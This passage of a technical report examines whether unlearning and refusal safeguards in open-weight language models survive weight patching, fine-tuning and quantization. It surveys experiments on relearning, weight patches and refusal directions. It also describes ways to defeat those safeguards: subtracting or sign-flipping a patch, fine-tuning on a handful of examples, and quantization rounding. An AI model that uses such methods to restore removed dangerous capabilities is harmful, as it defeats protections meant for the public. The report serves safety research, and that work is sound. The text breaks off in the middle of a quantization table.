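The cheapest way to make a corrected D1 is to copy the developer's change onto it. The removal is the difference between two files, r = B′ − B, and anyone who has both can compute it by subtracting one from the other, weight by weight. Adding the result to D1 gives

patched D1 = D1 + (B′ − B) = B + d1 + r

This weight patch does for a complete copy what loading on B′ does for an adapter. It requires no training or data, so D1's maker doesn't have to find or disclose the fine-tuning data. The same patch can be applied to every fine-tune of B. The merge M already contains half of r, so it would need only the other half. A distilled model that started from random weights can't use the patch because its weights don't correspond to B's.

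### When the patch has the same effect on a derivative

Developers design and test r on B, and D1 is a different model. To see what could change, let f(w) be a score for dangerous ability when the weights are w. For small changes, a second-order expansion around B gives

f(B + d1 + r) ≈ f(B) + g·d1 + g·r + ½ d1ᵀH d1 + ½ rᵀH r + d1ᵀH r

Here g lists how much the score changes with each weight. H has an entry for every pair of weights, recording how far a change in one alters the effect of a change in the other. Subtracting the same expansion for the unpatched D1 leaves

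effect of the patch on D1 ≈ effect of the patch on B + d1ᵀH r

If the cross term, d1ᵀH r, is close to zero, the patch has the same effect on D1 as it had on B. This happens when the fine-tuning was slight, or when it changed parts of the network that don't interact with the parts the removal changed. The patch is probably better suited to a model fine-tuned for Portuguese than to one fine-tuned for microbiology. If either the fine-tuning or the removal made a large change to the weights, the expansion becomes unreliable.

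A model with two weights shows how the cross term can spoil a removal. Suppose y is how strongly the model detects a dangerous question, x is how strongly detection blocks the answer, and dangerous ability is 1 − xy. The original model detects dangerous questions but doesn't block the answers, and the removal adds the block. Someone fine-tuning the original for another purpose happens to weaken the detection.

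| Model | x (block) | y (detection) | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Patched D1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

On B, the removal lowers the ability by 1 and the fine-tuning has no effect, so adding the two effects gives a predicted ability of 0. The actual ability is 0.7, and the difference is the cross term. If the fine-tuning had reduced y only to 0.9, the patched model's ability would have been 0.1.

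The same calculation applies to the skill D1's maker wanted. A veterinary fine-tune may depend on the general biology knowledge that the removal disrupts. Tests on B′ would not reveal the problem, since B never had the veterinary skill.

### Reapplying an unlearning update after fine-tuning

McKinney and colleagues tested weight patches made with their own unlearning method, K-FADE, and with two rivals. K-FADE takes a few large steps of the form

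new weights = old weights + η G⁻¹u

where u is the direction that raises the error on the forget set fastest and η sets the size of the step. G measures how much any combination of weight changes would alter the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step small in directions that matter for those outputs and large in the others. The full G would have a row and a column for every weight, so K-FADE uses an approximation that stores two much smaller tables for each layer.

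They applied eight steps to Zephyr-7B, four targeting biology and four targeting cybersecurity, and changed only part of layers 3 to 6. That is roughly 6.5 percent of the model's weights, so the patch would be a fairly small file. They compared this with RMU and ELM, a method that steers the model towards harmless but fluent answers on the forget set. The last column of the table shows the average per-token divergence from the original model's outputs on 30,000 everyday instructions.

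| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | Change in ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 58.4% | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

All three removed about the same amount by this benchmark, but K-FADE changed other behaviour least. That should help if the update is used as a patch, since a change with little effect on ordinary outputs is less likely to interfere with a fine-tune.

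Next, McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights for 200 steps of eight texts each, using Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers, or a small part of the forget set. This brought back nearly all of the biology score, an effect called relearning. For RMU and ELM, even the Wikipedia articles were enough. Adding the stored update to the fine-tuned models then lowered the score again, including in models that had just trained on the forget set. K-FADE's update did this consistently better than those of RMU and ELM. The paper shows the final scores only as bars in a chart, without numbers.

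It is also unclear how closely the experiment matches D1. The paper's formula defines the fine-tuned model as a derivative of the original. Its account of the experiment instead has the fine-tuning start from the cleaned models, with the original as a control. In that case the weights after the patch would be

B + r + d2 + r = B + d2 + 2r

so the models received the removal twice, while D1 would get it once. That would be a reasonable test of the use McKinney and colleagues recommend, in which a company fine-tunes its own model for customers and restores the unlearning each time. For D1, the result is encouraging but indirect.

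The side effects matter more for some derivatives than for the base model. The K-FADE model produced gibberish when asked how a virus enters a host cell. ELM's model failed at simple C programs and answered one question about code with a remark about black holes. A general chatbot might still be usable with either fault, but the K-FADE patch would ruin a biology tutor and the ELM patch would ruin a coding assistant.

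### Updates computed on an earlier checkpoint

Other unlearning methods have transferred badly. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on facts about 200 invented authors and then tried to remove a tenth of them. They ran five unlearning methods directly on the fine-tuned model. They also ran each method on the model as it was before fine-tuning, scaled the resulting change in weights by an amount chosen on a separate set of questions, and added it to the fine-tuned model.

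In the table, "forgotten" is the share of questions about the unwanted authors that the model no longer answered correctly. "Kept" is the share of questions about the other authors that it still answered acceptably. NPO, SatImp and UNDIAL are unlearning methods with different training objectives.

| Method | Forgotten, direct | Forgotten, as a patch | Kept, direct | Kept, as a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
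| NPO | 66% | 67% | 92% | 71% |
| RMU | 85% | 77% | 97% | 77% |
| Gradient difference | 46% | 75% | 90% | 40% |
| SatImp | 72% | 72% | 77% | 51% |
| UNDIAL | 52% | 82% | 89% | 39% |

Most of the five patches made the model forget at least as much as direct unlearning did, but all of them also destroyed much of what it should have kept. Some of the apparent forgetting may be damage too, because the scoring counts gibberish as a forgotten fact.

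This was a harder test than patching D1 would be. The earlier model had not been trained on the invented authors, so it had no knowledge of them to unlearn, and unlearning could not target the right weights. B, however, already has the dangerous knowledge when its developer computes r. The experiment is closer to a case in which a fine-tuner teaches D1 dangerous material that B never had and that the developer's patch was not made to remove.

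Rezaei and colleagues had more success with the opposite procedure. They trained the earlier model on the unwanted facts, measured how its weights changed, and subtracted that change from the fine-tuned model, with a correction computed from facts that should stay. The resulting model forgot 81 percent of the unwanted facts and kept 85 percent of those that should stay. In another experiment, the model learned about the authors and then trained on 20 million tokens (word fragments) of ordinary web text. It forgot 83 percent when the change was computed on a checkpoint from before it learned about the authors, and 73 percent when the checkpoint already knew about them. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that existing knowledge of the facts blurs the measurement. For a subject like virology, which is spread throughout the training data, a checkpoint from before the model learned any of it may be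 too primitive to be useful.

### Would it be safer to repeat the unlearning on each derivative?

Instead of transferring an update, a developer could run the unlearning procedure again on every derivative, but this may work less well on some derivatives than on others. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the order of training changed the outcome of unlearning. They unlearned a set of polite refusals, chosen as a convenient target. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one round of training backwards on the refusals lowered their average log-probability by 14.9 if the model had learned them first among four datasets, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. A derivative whose maker trained it on dangerous material last might resist unlearning in the same way.

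They also proved a result for linear regression, a far simpler kind of model. If Δ₀ is the difference in weights between two models that learned the same data in different orders, then after t identical unlearning steps the difference is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

where I leaves a vector unchanged and M depends only on the forget set and the step size. The gap grows exponentially in the directions that the forget set uses, so the two models can't both end up close to one that never saw the data.

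In this setting, a weight patch instead adds the same r to both models, so the gap stays at Δ₀ however large r is. A patch is therefore more predictable than repeated unlearning, at least for linear models, but it can't adjust to a derivative that needs a stronger removal. Yu and colleagues did not test patches, and in a language model the cross term would still differ between derivatives.

### Letting the holder repair the damage

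*ZK-APEX*, by Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), divides the work of unlearning between the developer and the holder of a derivative. They consider phone keyboards and photo apps, where a company distributes one model and each device adapts it to its owner's private data. They note that sending every device the same unlearning update often damages this adaptation.

In their scheme, the company scores each weight by how much it matters for the unwanted data and publishes a mask, a list of the weights to set to zero. Applying the mask alone would make a personalised model much less accurate, because many of those weights also matter for the owner's data. The device therefore adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, using a formula and no further training. It uses the private data to estimate how the weights interact, so if the mask deletes one of two weights with overlapping effects,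 the other can be adjusted to make up for part of the loss.

The device then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that it zeroed the listed weights and computed the correction by the agreed rule. The company can check the proof without seeing the model or the data.

Maheri and colleagues report that the correction recovered about 99 percent of the personalised accuracy in an image classifier. In OPT-125M, a language model trained on computer code, it recovered about 70 percent of the original accuracy. For the image model, generating a proof took around two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory, and the proof was about 400 megabytes in size.

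The repair step directly addresses the harmful side of the cross term because it accounts for training that only the holder knows about. But the language result is much weaker than the image result, and OPT-125M, with 125 million weights, is less than a fiftieth the size of Zephyr. The proof certifies only that the procedure was followed, so it will still be valid if the mask misses some of the dangerous knowledge. It also cannot show that the holder deleted the old file.

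A cryptographic proof adds little for a public derivative, because anyone can download the new weights and compare them with the old ones. It would be more useful for companies' private fine-tunes, which don't appear in public records, provided the developer knew which companies to ask.

### A patch tested on published fine-tunes

The experiments so far used derivatives that the researchers made themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested patches on other people's models from Hugging Face. Its patch strengthens refusals but leaves dangerous knowledge in place, so it can carry over only the weakest kind of removal.

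They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the developer's official chat model and compared the average activations. The difference between the averages gives a direction, v, associated with harmful requests and refusals. For each table of weights, W, that adds to the model's running activations, the patch is

ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

For an input x, the patched table outputs Wx + λv(v·Wx), so the part of the output along v is multiplied by 1 + λ. The main version uses a separate v for each layer and sets λ to 0.2 in small models, which increases that part by 20 percent. Setting λ to −1 would delete it, as abliteration does.

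The main comparison used eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, including fine-tunes for coding and cybersecurity, an abliterated model and Meta's version from before chat training. Han and Takahashi also tested RESTA, an earlier method that is a true weight patch. It trains the chat model to behave unsafely, subtracts the unsafe weights from the original ones, and adds half the difference to each derivative. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

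| Model | Resists harmful requests | Resists hacking requests | Answers harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official chat model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Eight derivatives, unpatched | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

Both patches raised average resistance to harmful requests above that of the official model, and both were made without information about how the derivatives were trained. RESTA's result is more relevant here because it shows that a single weight difference can help a varied group of published derivatives. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that the knowledge scores are too low to show whether the patches did any harm.

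The averages also obscure failures. With the Safety Direction Adapter, three of the eight models got worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points across the four scores. One of them recovered when Han and Takahashi recomputed v with a different set of harmless prompts. In four derivatives of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, resistance to harmful requests rose by 5.6 points, but the score for answering harmless ones fell by 7.6, so the overall average fell slightly.

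Nobody could have predicted from the weights which models would benefit. Han and Takahashi measured how far each derivative's refusal direction had moved from the official model's, on a scale where 1 means no change. The Llama derivatives ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. One that had drifted a long way gained 6.5 points overall, while a Qwen derivative with almost no drift gained 0.1. Each patched model therefore needs its own test, which makes a universal patch less convenient.

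These figures are rough because the three AI judges who graded the answers agreed unanimously on only 22 percent of them. In some groups, using a single judge's grades could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how the patched models would respond to someone who keeps rewording a request.

The patch multiplies the part of the output that lies along v, so the formula also suggests that it will have no effect if abliteration has already removed that part. Among the larger models, uncensored derivatives tended to change less than ones built for safety, which is consistent with this.

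### Other versions and unrelated models

A developer with hundreds of models would save a lot of work if a patch made for one version also worked on the next. Rezaei and colleagues' experiments with OLMo-2-7B, whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout its training, give some idea of how well a weight change transfers between versions. They trained the model on false statements about well-known people and things, which cut its accuracy on questions about them from 49.8 to 37.6 percent. Subtracting a weight change computed on the checkpoint just before this training restored accuracy to 47.8 percent. Subtracting one computed on a checkpoint about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier restored it to 45.7 percent.

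False statements may be unusually easy to undo. On the invented authors, a patch from the same early OLMo checkpoint left the model with 64 percent of what it should have kept, compared with 82 percent for a patch from the latest checkpoint. Distance also usually did more harm to updates from ordinary unlearning. RMU's patch kept 77 percent when it came from the chat version of Llama and 36 percent when it came from the version before chat training, though gradient difference did better with the older version. A patch for a neighbouring version is worth trying, but it would be better for a developer to compute one for each version that has many derivatives.

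Between models that trained separately, plain addition fails because their weights don't correspond. This also rules out an ordinary patch when the developer makes B′ from scratch on filtered data. The formula then gives

D1 + (B′ − B) = B′ + d1

which keeps nothing of D1 except its fine-tuning. The dangerous knowledge would probably be gone, along with most of the useful skill.

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, offer a partial remedy. Their method, Theseus, runs the same inputs through both models and finds the rotations that best line up their activations. If T_in and T_out are the rotations for a layer's inputs and outputs, a change τ in the first model becomes

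τ_new = T_out τ T_inᵀ

in the second, even if the second has wider layers. They tried this on two image models with different training data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the second model's average accuracy over eight tasks by 31.6 points. Changes transported from the first model raised it by 5.8 points when Theseus used one batch of images for the alignment, and by 7.8 points with two. Padding the old change with zeros to fit the wider layers lowered accuracy slightly.

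A quarter of the benefit of fine-tuning is useful if it takes almost no work to get, but a removal at a quarter of its strength would probably leave most of the capability intact. Rinaldi and colleagues studied added skills, so Theseus might be more useful for moving d1 onto a clean model than for moving r onto an old one. The derivative's maker would then start from a safe base and could regain the rest of the skill with some further training.

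### The holder has to want it

The developer can patch a public derivative without its maker's help. It can download D1, add r, test the result and, if the licence allows, publish it under a new name. A program could do this for thousands of models. However, the original D1 would remain available, and its users would still have little incentive to replace their copies.

Someone who wants the dangerous capability can keep the old file, or subtract r from the patched one to recover D1, apart from rounding error. Flipping the sign of the Safety Direction Adapter's patch makes it weaken refusals, so Han and Takahashi plan to review potential misuse before they release the directions.

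## Does a removal last when the cleaned model is fine-tuned?

A derivative of the cleaned model, such as D2, inherits the removal and needs no patch, but its own fine-tuning may bring the capability back. Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do some job unrelated to weapons better, while a few want the dangerous capability itself. The two groups train on different data, so a removal could survive ordinary fine-tuning but fail when someone tries to restore the capability.

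Deliberate recovery matters most if the developer cleaned the model before its first release. If B was ever public, someone who wants the capability can download B, or an old derivative such as D1, and skip the training. Accidental recovery is a problem either way, because the maker of D2 chose the cleaned version and may tell users it is safe.

### Refusals can disappear by accident

Researchers usually measure the loss of refusals by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) considers chat models whose rate is close to zero before fine-tuning. Citing earlier experiments, it says the rate rose sharply after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content, in some cases reaching its maximum after as few as 100 examples. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), the rate rose in Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights after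 fine-tuning on school maths problems, on film reviews labelled by mood, and on code. It rose further when the researchers mixed harmful examples into the data.

Other harmless data do no damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 100 ordinary instructions with harmless answers, and its average harm score on 520 dangerous requests went from 1.01 to 1.00. The study then rewrote each instruction in four ways, each more likely than the last to make the model refuse, and kept the original answer. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 6 percent of the mildest versions and 88 percent of the strongest. Fine-tuning on these versions trained the model to answer prompts it would otherwise have refused, and the versions it had refused more often did more damage.

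This suggests that some fine-tunes are much more likely than others to lose their refusals by accident. Training data for a pharmacist's assistant or a network security tool would include many questions that sound dangerous but have legitimate answers, while data for a Portuguese poetry model would include few. The derivatives at greatest risk may therefore be those in fields close to the dangerous capability, where losing refusals matters most.

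Researchers disagree about why refusals are fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier work. Refusal training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or it may depend on a small fraction of the weights. The model may also drift back towards what it learned in pretraining, which used far more data. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that forgetting alone doesn't adequately explain the problem, because the damage is concentrated in the internal directions that trigger refusals.

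According to *When Safety Routing Breaks*, benign fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that routes harmful requests to a refusal. This would explain why refusals are easy both to lose and to restore. It also fits Han and Takahashi's finding that their small patches strengthened refusals.

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals needs very little data. In *RefusalGuard*, ten synthetic harmful examples were enough to quickly degrade refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whether the researchers trained an adapter or used another lightweight method. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen for such examples with a toxicity filter, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* points out that the filter won't catch harmless examples that weaken refusals.

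### Unlearned knowledge returns quickly to someone who wants it

By 2024 there was strong evidence that fine-tuning could undo unlearning. Unlearning is supposed to be more durable than refusal training, since a model without the knowledge has nothing to reveal when its refusals fail. But *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) cited work in which a few steps of fine-tuning undid both. In Deeb and Roger's relearning test the same year, models recovered facts that were not in the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) credits Łucki and colleagues with finding in 2024 that even texts on other topics could bring removed knowledge back.

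Later experiments showed that it takes little training to undo a removal. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cleaned Zephyr-7B with a close relative of RMU. Their method adds a vector, either random or linked to a concept such as truthfulness, to the model's activations for dangerous text. They then fine-tuned each cleaned model for three passes over five texts from the forget set. The original model scored 63.9 percent on the biology questions in WMDP.

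| Vector used in the unlearning | Biology score after unlearning | After training on five biology texts | After training on five cybersecurity texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 59.0% | 58.1% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5% | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 44.8% | 28.1% |

With the random vector, fine-tuning on five texts restored most of the lost score. Five texts about cybersecurity worked almost as well as five about biology, though they can't have taught the model virology. The biology knowledge must still have been in the weights, behind a block that covered both subjects, and the fine-tuning removed the block.

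The other three versions are less resistant than they look. The truthfulness model's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell from 54.9 to 47.4 percent during the training on biology texts, so its low biology score may partly reflect general damage. Dang and colleagues also deleted the direction in the activations that separates the cleaned model from the original, which restored all four models to between 62.5 and 63.8 percent on biology. An attacker who has only B′ can't use this method, because it requires the original model, but the result confirms that all four had kept the knowledge. Fine-tuning also recovered the knowledge fully when it used more texts from the forget set, or a small number of general texts in the same field.

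### Some models resist because nothing was removed, or because they no longer work

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) shows that a model may regain nothing after fine-tuning for two reasons other than secure removal. Ataee and Triantafillou used different methods to unlearn the WMDP subjects from Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained 11 of the resulting models, each for five passes through 50 documents from the forget set.

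They also measured how much each method had changed the model internally. For each weight wᵢ they computed

Fᵢ = average over the texts of (∂L/∂wᵢ)²

where L is the model's error on a text. Fᵢ is large if a small change in that weight would strongly affect the error. The size of the change in these values from the original model to the cleaned one, as a percentage of the original values, measures how far the unlearning altered the way the model handles those texts. They did this separately for dangerous text and for ordinary Wikipedia text.

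| Unlearning methods | Internal change on dangerous text | Internal change on ordinary text | Accuracy regained on WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 0.1% | 0.2 to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1 to 7.6% | 0.2 to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8 to 14.2% | 11.4 to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

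The models treated with ATU, RSV and Obliviate regained almost nothing because unlearning had lowered their scores on the dangerous questions by less than 1 percent of the original value. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set worse, and the other two methods in the last row had reduced the scores to the level of guessing, but they had also wrecked the models. After gradient ascent, the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was about a thousand times higher than before, and fine-tuning on fifty documents was not enough to repair the damage.

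Only the five models in the middle row had lost some of the knowledge and still worked, and all five recovered it. Ataee and Triantafillou report relative losses, which can be used to estimate the size of the recovery. If a 55 percent loss reduced a model to guessing, at about 25 percent accuracy, its original accuracy was about 56 percent. RMU's 48 percent loss was then about 27 points, and relearning restored 27.4. Adaptive-RMU lost about 30 points and regained 30.2. By this estimate, relearning reversed both removals almost completely.

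The outcome also depended on the model. By the same internal measure, RMU clearly changed Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed Qwen3-32B. A developer who applies a published method to a new model needs to confirm that the method removed something before testing whether the removal lasts.

This experiment used relearning data from the forget set, so it shows what happens when someone deliberately tries to recover the knowledge. People making ordinary derivatives would rarely have such documents.

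### Image classifiers recovered without seeing the forgotten images

General biology and dangerous biology overlap, so it is hard to say exactly what a language model should know after unlearning. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using small image classifiers. They trained the classifiers on 50,000 labelled pictures, then tried to make them forget 500 specific ones. Because the models were small, they could also train a new one from scratch without those 500 pictures, which gave them a perfect removal for comparison.

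Siddiqui and colleagues focused on pictures of atypical aeroplanes, which models tend to classify correctly only if they have trained on them. A model will recognise a typical aeroplane even in a photograph it has never seen, so a correct answer is little evidence that it remembers the photograph. The model trained from scratch without the atypical pictures classified just under 50 percent of them correctly.

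Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about the same level. The researchers then fine-tuned the cleaned models on only the retained pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 percent for three of the methods, including Circuit Breakers, which like RMU changes a model's activations. The same fine-tuning didn't change the accuracy of the model trained from scratch. The retained pictures therefore didn't contain enough information to classify the forgotten ones, and the cleaned models must have kept that information in their weights.

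A likely reason is that the original model was already very good at the retained pictures. If unlearning moves the weights only a short distance, further training on the retained pictures can move them back to roughly where they started, which also restores the model's ability on the forgotten pictures.

Siddiqui and colleagues found two signs of how well a removal would hold, and both are consistent with this explanation. The first is the distance between the original and cleaned weights,

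‖B′ − B‖₂ = √(sum of the squared changes in all weights)

Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better. The second sign comes from mixing the two models in different proportions:

mixed weights = (1 − α)B + αB′, with α going from 0 to 1

If every mixture of the two models' weights works well, the models lie in the same region of low error, and fine-tuning can move one to the other. If accuracy collapses partway, a barrier of high error separates them. The model trained from scratch was behind such a barrier, while the model produced by SCRUB, one of the methods that failed, was not. How far the weights moved was a more reliable sign of resistance to relearning than whether there was a barrier. One method created a barrier without moving the weights far, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them further.

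In this report's notation, the distance is the size of r, so anyone with B and B′ can compute it without further training. A small r is less likely to damage a derivative when a developer adds it as a weight patch, but these results suggest that it is also easier to undo. A developer with many existing derivatives to fix might reasonably accept a smaller change than one preparing a first release. Large changes also have a drawback, since the methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

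It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, which are thousands of times larger and learn a subject from many overlapping texts. The experiment also used the developer's own training data for the relearning. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retained pictures with new ones of the same kind, recovery was somewhat weaker. The maker of D2 would usually be closer to using new data, though most language models have already trained on Wikipedia and other public texts that fine-tuners often use.

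### Can unrelated text bring the knowledge back?

It is unclear whether fine-tuning a language model on a different subject is enough to accidentally restore a removed capability. Experiments have given conflicting results, even with the same model and similar text.

| Experiment | Unlearning method | Text used for fine-tuning | Amount of training | Did the knowledge return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
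| McKinney and colleagues, on WMDP biology | RMU and ELM | Wikipedia articles | 1,600 texts, changing all weights | Nearly all of it |
| Dang and colleagues, on WMDP | Two relatives of RMU | Wikipedia articles | 5 to 1,000 texts, three passes, training an adapter | No |
| Yoon and colleagues, on Harry Potter trivia | Gradient ascent and NPO | Meaningless filler text | Same number of steps as for related text | About as much as with related text |

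McKinney and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both used Zephyr-7B and Wikipedia but got different results. The length of training can't explain the difference, because Dang and colleagues' longest run processed about 3,000 texts, counting repeats, and still recovered nothing. The retain set doesn't seem to explain it either. Dang and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set during unlearning, so their cleaned models already handled it almost as the original did, and further training on it might have little to undo. But Li and colleagues, who designed RMU, used the same retain set.

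That leaves the unlearning methods and the kind of fine-tuning. An adapter limits how the weights can change, so it may be less likely than full fine-tuning to disturb a removal by chance. This is only a guess, since neither experiment compared the two kinds of fine-tuning on the same cleaned model. That comparison would take few resources and would be useful because so many derivatives are adapters.

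In the experiments in *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, fine-tuning on harmless text always undid some of the unlearning, and text that overlapped more with the forget set undid more. For WMDP, the moderately related text was general college biology written by an AI model. This suggests that a cleaned model fine-tuned as a biology tutor would be riskier than one fine-tuned as a legal assistant.

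Yoon and colleagues dispute how much the subject of the fine-tuning text matters. They point out that *BLUR* compared datasets of different sizes after one pass through each, so the larger ones got more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest score each one reached, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "lorem ipsum" filler did about as well.

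The filler result may overstate how much knowledge came back. The score measures how many words a model's answers share with the original model's answers. Gradient ascent can leave a model writing nonsense, and almost any further training might repair some of that, raising the score without restoring any facts. Taking the best result from many steps also favours scores that are high by chance.

The second experiment is more convincing because an answer counts as correct only if it contains the exact name. A Llama model had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned the facts about ten of them. The test questions gave details such as an author's birthplace and birth date and asked for the author's full name. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different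 authors, worded almost the same as the test questions.

The questions about different authors consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. At one setting of gradient ascent, they did so after a few updates, while other questions about the forgotten authors themselves never did. Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences as

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

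where an edit adds, deletes or changes one character. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for the questions about the same ones. They conclude that the form of a sentence matters more than its topic.

This may explain a strange result from 2024. According to Yoon and colleagues, Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn the business questions in MMLU, then found that training it on other subjects, such as chemistry, restored its ability to answer them. Chemistry has little to do with business, but all MMLU questions have the same multiple-choice form. WMDP is multiple-choice too, so a derivative trained on ordinary school exams might regain part of its WMDP score. WMDP doesn't measure whether the derivative would also write a better laboratory protocol.

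### Why training on one thing can restore another

A short calculation shows how text can restore knowledge that it doesn't contain. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, derive it for private information. Let g_T be the direction in which the weights would have to change to raise the error on the forgotten material fastest, and g_S the same for the new training data. One small training step of size η moves the weights by −ηg_S, so

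change in error on the forgotten material ≈ −η (g_T · g_S)

If the two directions are similar, the product is positive and the error on the forgotten material falls, even though none of that material is in the training data. If they are at right angles, the error doesn't change to first order, and if they are opposed, it rises. When the steps are too large, a second-order term can cancel the fall in error. Even if the error does fall, the model may still not produce the forgotten answer.

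Yoon and colleagues checked these directions in their cleaned models and found that questions with the same form as the forgotten ones pulled the weights in much the same direction. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a related explanation for text on the same topic. In its theory, unlearning makes the forgotten answers less likely but can leave intact the part of the model that would produce them, and related text may strengthen that part. The theory covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning. Knowledge of dangerous biology usually comes from pretraining, so the theory is at most an analogy for WMDP.

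A developer could also use this calculation to test popular fine-tuning datasets without training any derivatives, by comparing g_S for each dataset with g_T for the removed material. Datasets with a strong match would be the most likely to undo the removal. The result would hold only early in training, because both directions change as the weights move.

### When a model's own guesses are enough

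*Sleeping Secrets* tested whether someone who has none of the forgotten data can recover it. The researchers taught language models thousands of pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron archive. They then trained the models further on Wikipedia text, which made them worse at recalling the addresses. This stage involved no unlearning, so the models resemble derivatives that have lost some knowledge as a side effect of other training.

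To recover the addresses, the researchers had each model guess answers to questions. They kept the 50 guesses that the model rated most likely and trained an adapter on them, whether or not they were right. With GPT-2 Medium, recall of 100 test addresses rose from 42 to 63 percent. Gains across six models ranged from 6 to 21 percentage points.

The gain depended on the model having seen the addresses earlier. Li, Chen and colleagues loaded the same adapters on a matching model that had never trained on the test addresses, and it scored 13 percent before and after, so the adapters had not just made the model better at guessing addresses from names. However, the method failed when they replaced the addresses with random strings. A model that had once recalled 95 percent of these strings recalled 1 percent after the Wikipedia training and 2 percent after the attempted recovery. This kind of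 recovery seems to need a pattern, such as addresses built from people's names.

Explicit unlearning made a large difference. The researchers used NPO, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, to unlearn the addresses from GPT-2 Medium at two strengths:

| Model | Recall before the attempt | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on Wikipedia | 42% | 63% |
| Moderate unlearning with NPO | 71.0% | 71.3% |
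| Strong unlearning with NPO | 32.0% | 32.0% |

The moderate version was not very successful, because the model could still recall 71 percent of the addresses. The strong version left 68 addresses for the method to recover, and the method recovered none of them in three runs.

This is evidence that an ordinary fine-tune may not bring back knowledge that a developer has targeted for removal, but it covers only one small model and one unlearning method. The recovery method also relies on the model's own guesses, which strong unlearning may spoil. Training on real documents can give a different result. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiment, which included NPO among its unlearning methods, training on 50 documents from the forget set restored at least 5.9 points of accuracy to every model that had lost some knowledge and still worked.

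## Does a removal last when the cleaned model is quantized or pruned?

Quantizing a cleaned model rounds its weights, which can bring back much of what unlearning removed, even though quantization, unlike fine-tuning, adds no new data. The person quantizing the model only wants it to fit on a cheaper machine and may not know that the developer removed anything. Because quantized copies are so common, the removed capability could often return without anyone intending it.

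### How rounding cancels a small change

Unlearning should damage a model's knowledge of one subject and spare the rest, so developers usually try to change the weights as little as possible. One way is to use a low learning rate, which keeps each training step small. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that three popular unlearning benchmarks use peak rates of 0.00001 or less, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B at a peak of 0.0003. Many methods also penalise changes in the model's behaviour on the retain set, which further limits how much the weights change.

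Quantization handles the weights in blocks. In the simple version that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the gap between neighbouring levels is

step = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits, and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of the step. Suppose the weights in a block run from −0.08 to 0.08, and unlearning lowers one of them from 0.031 to 0.029:

| Precision | Levels | Step | 0.031 becomes | 0.029 becomes |
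|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 16 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
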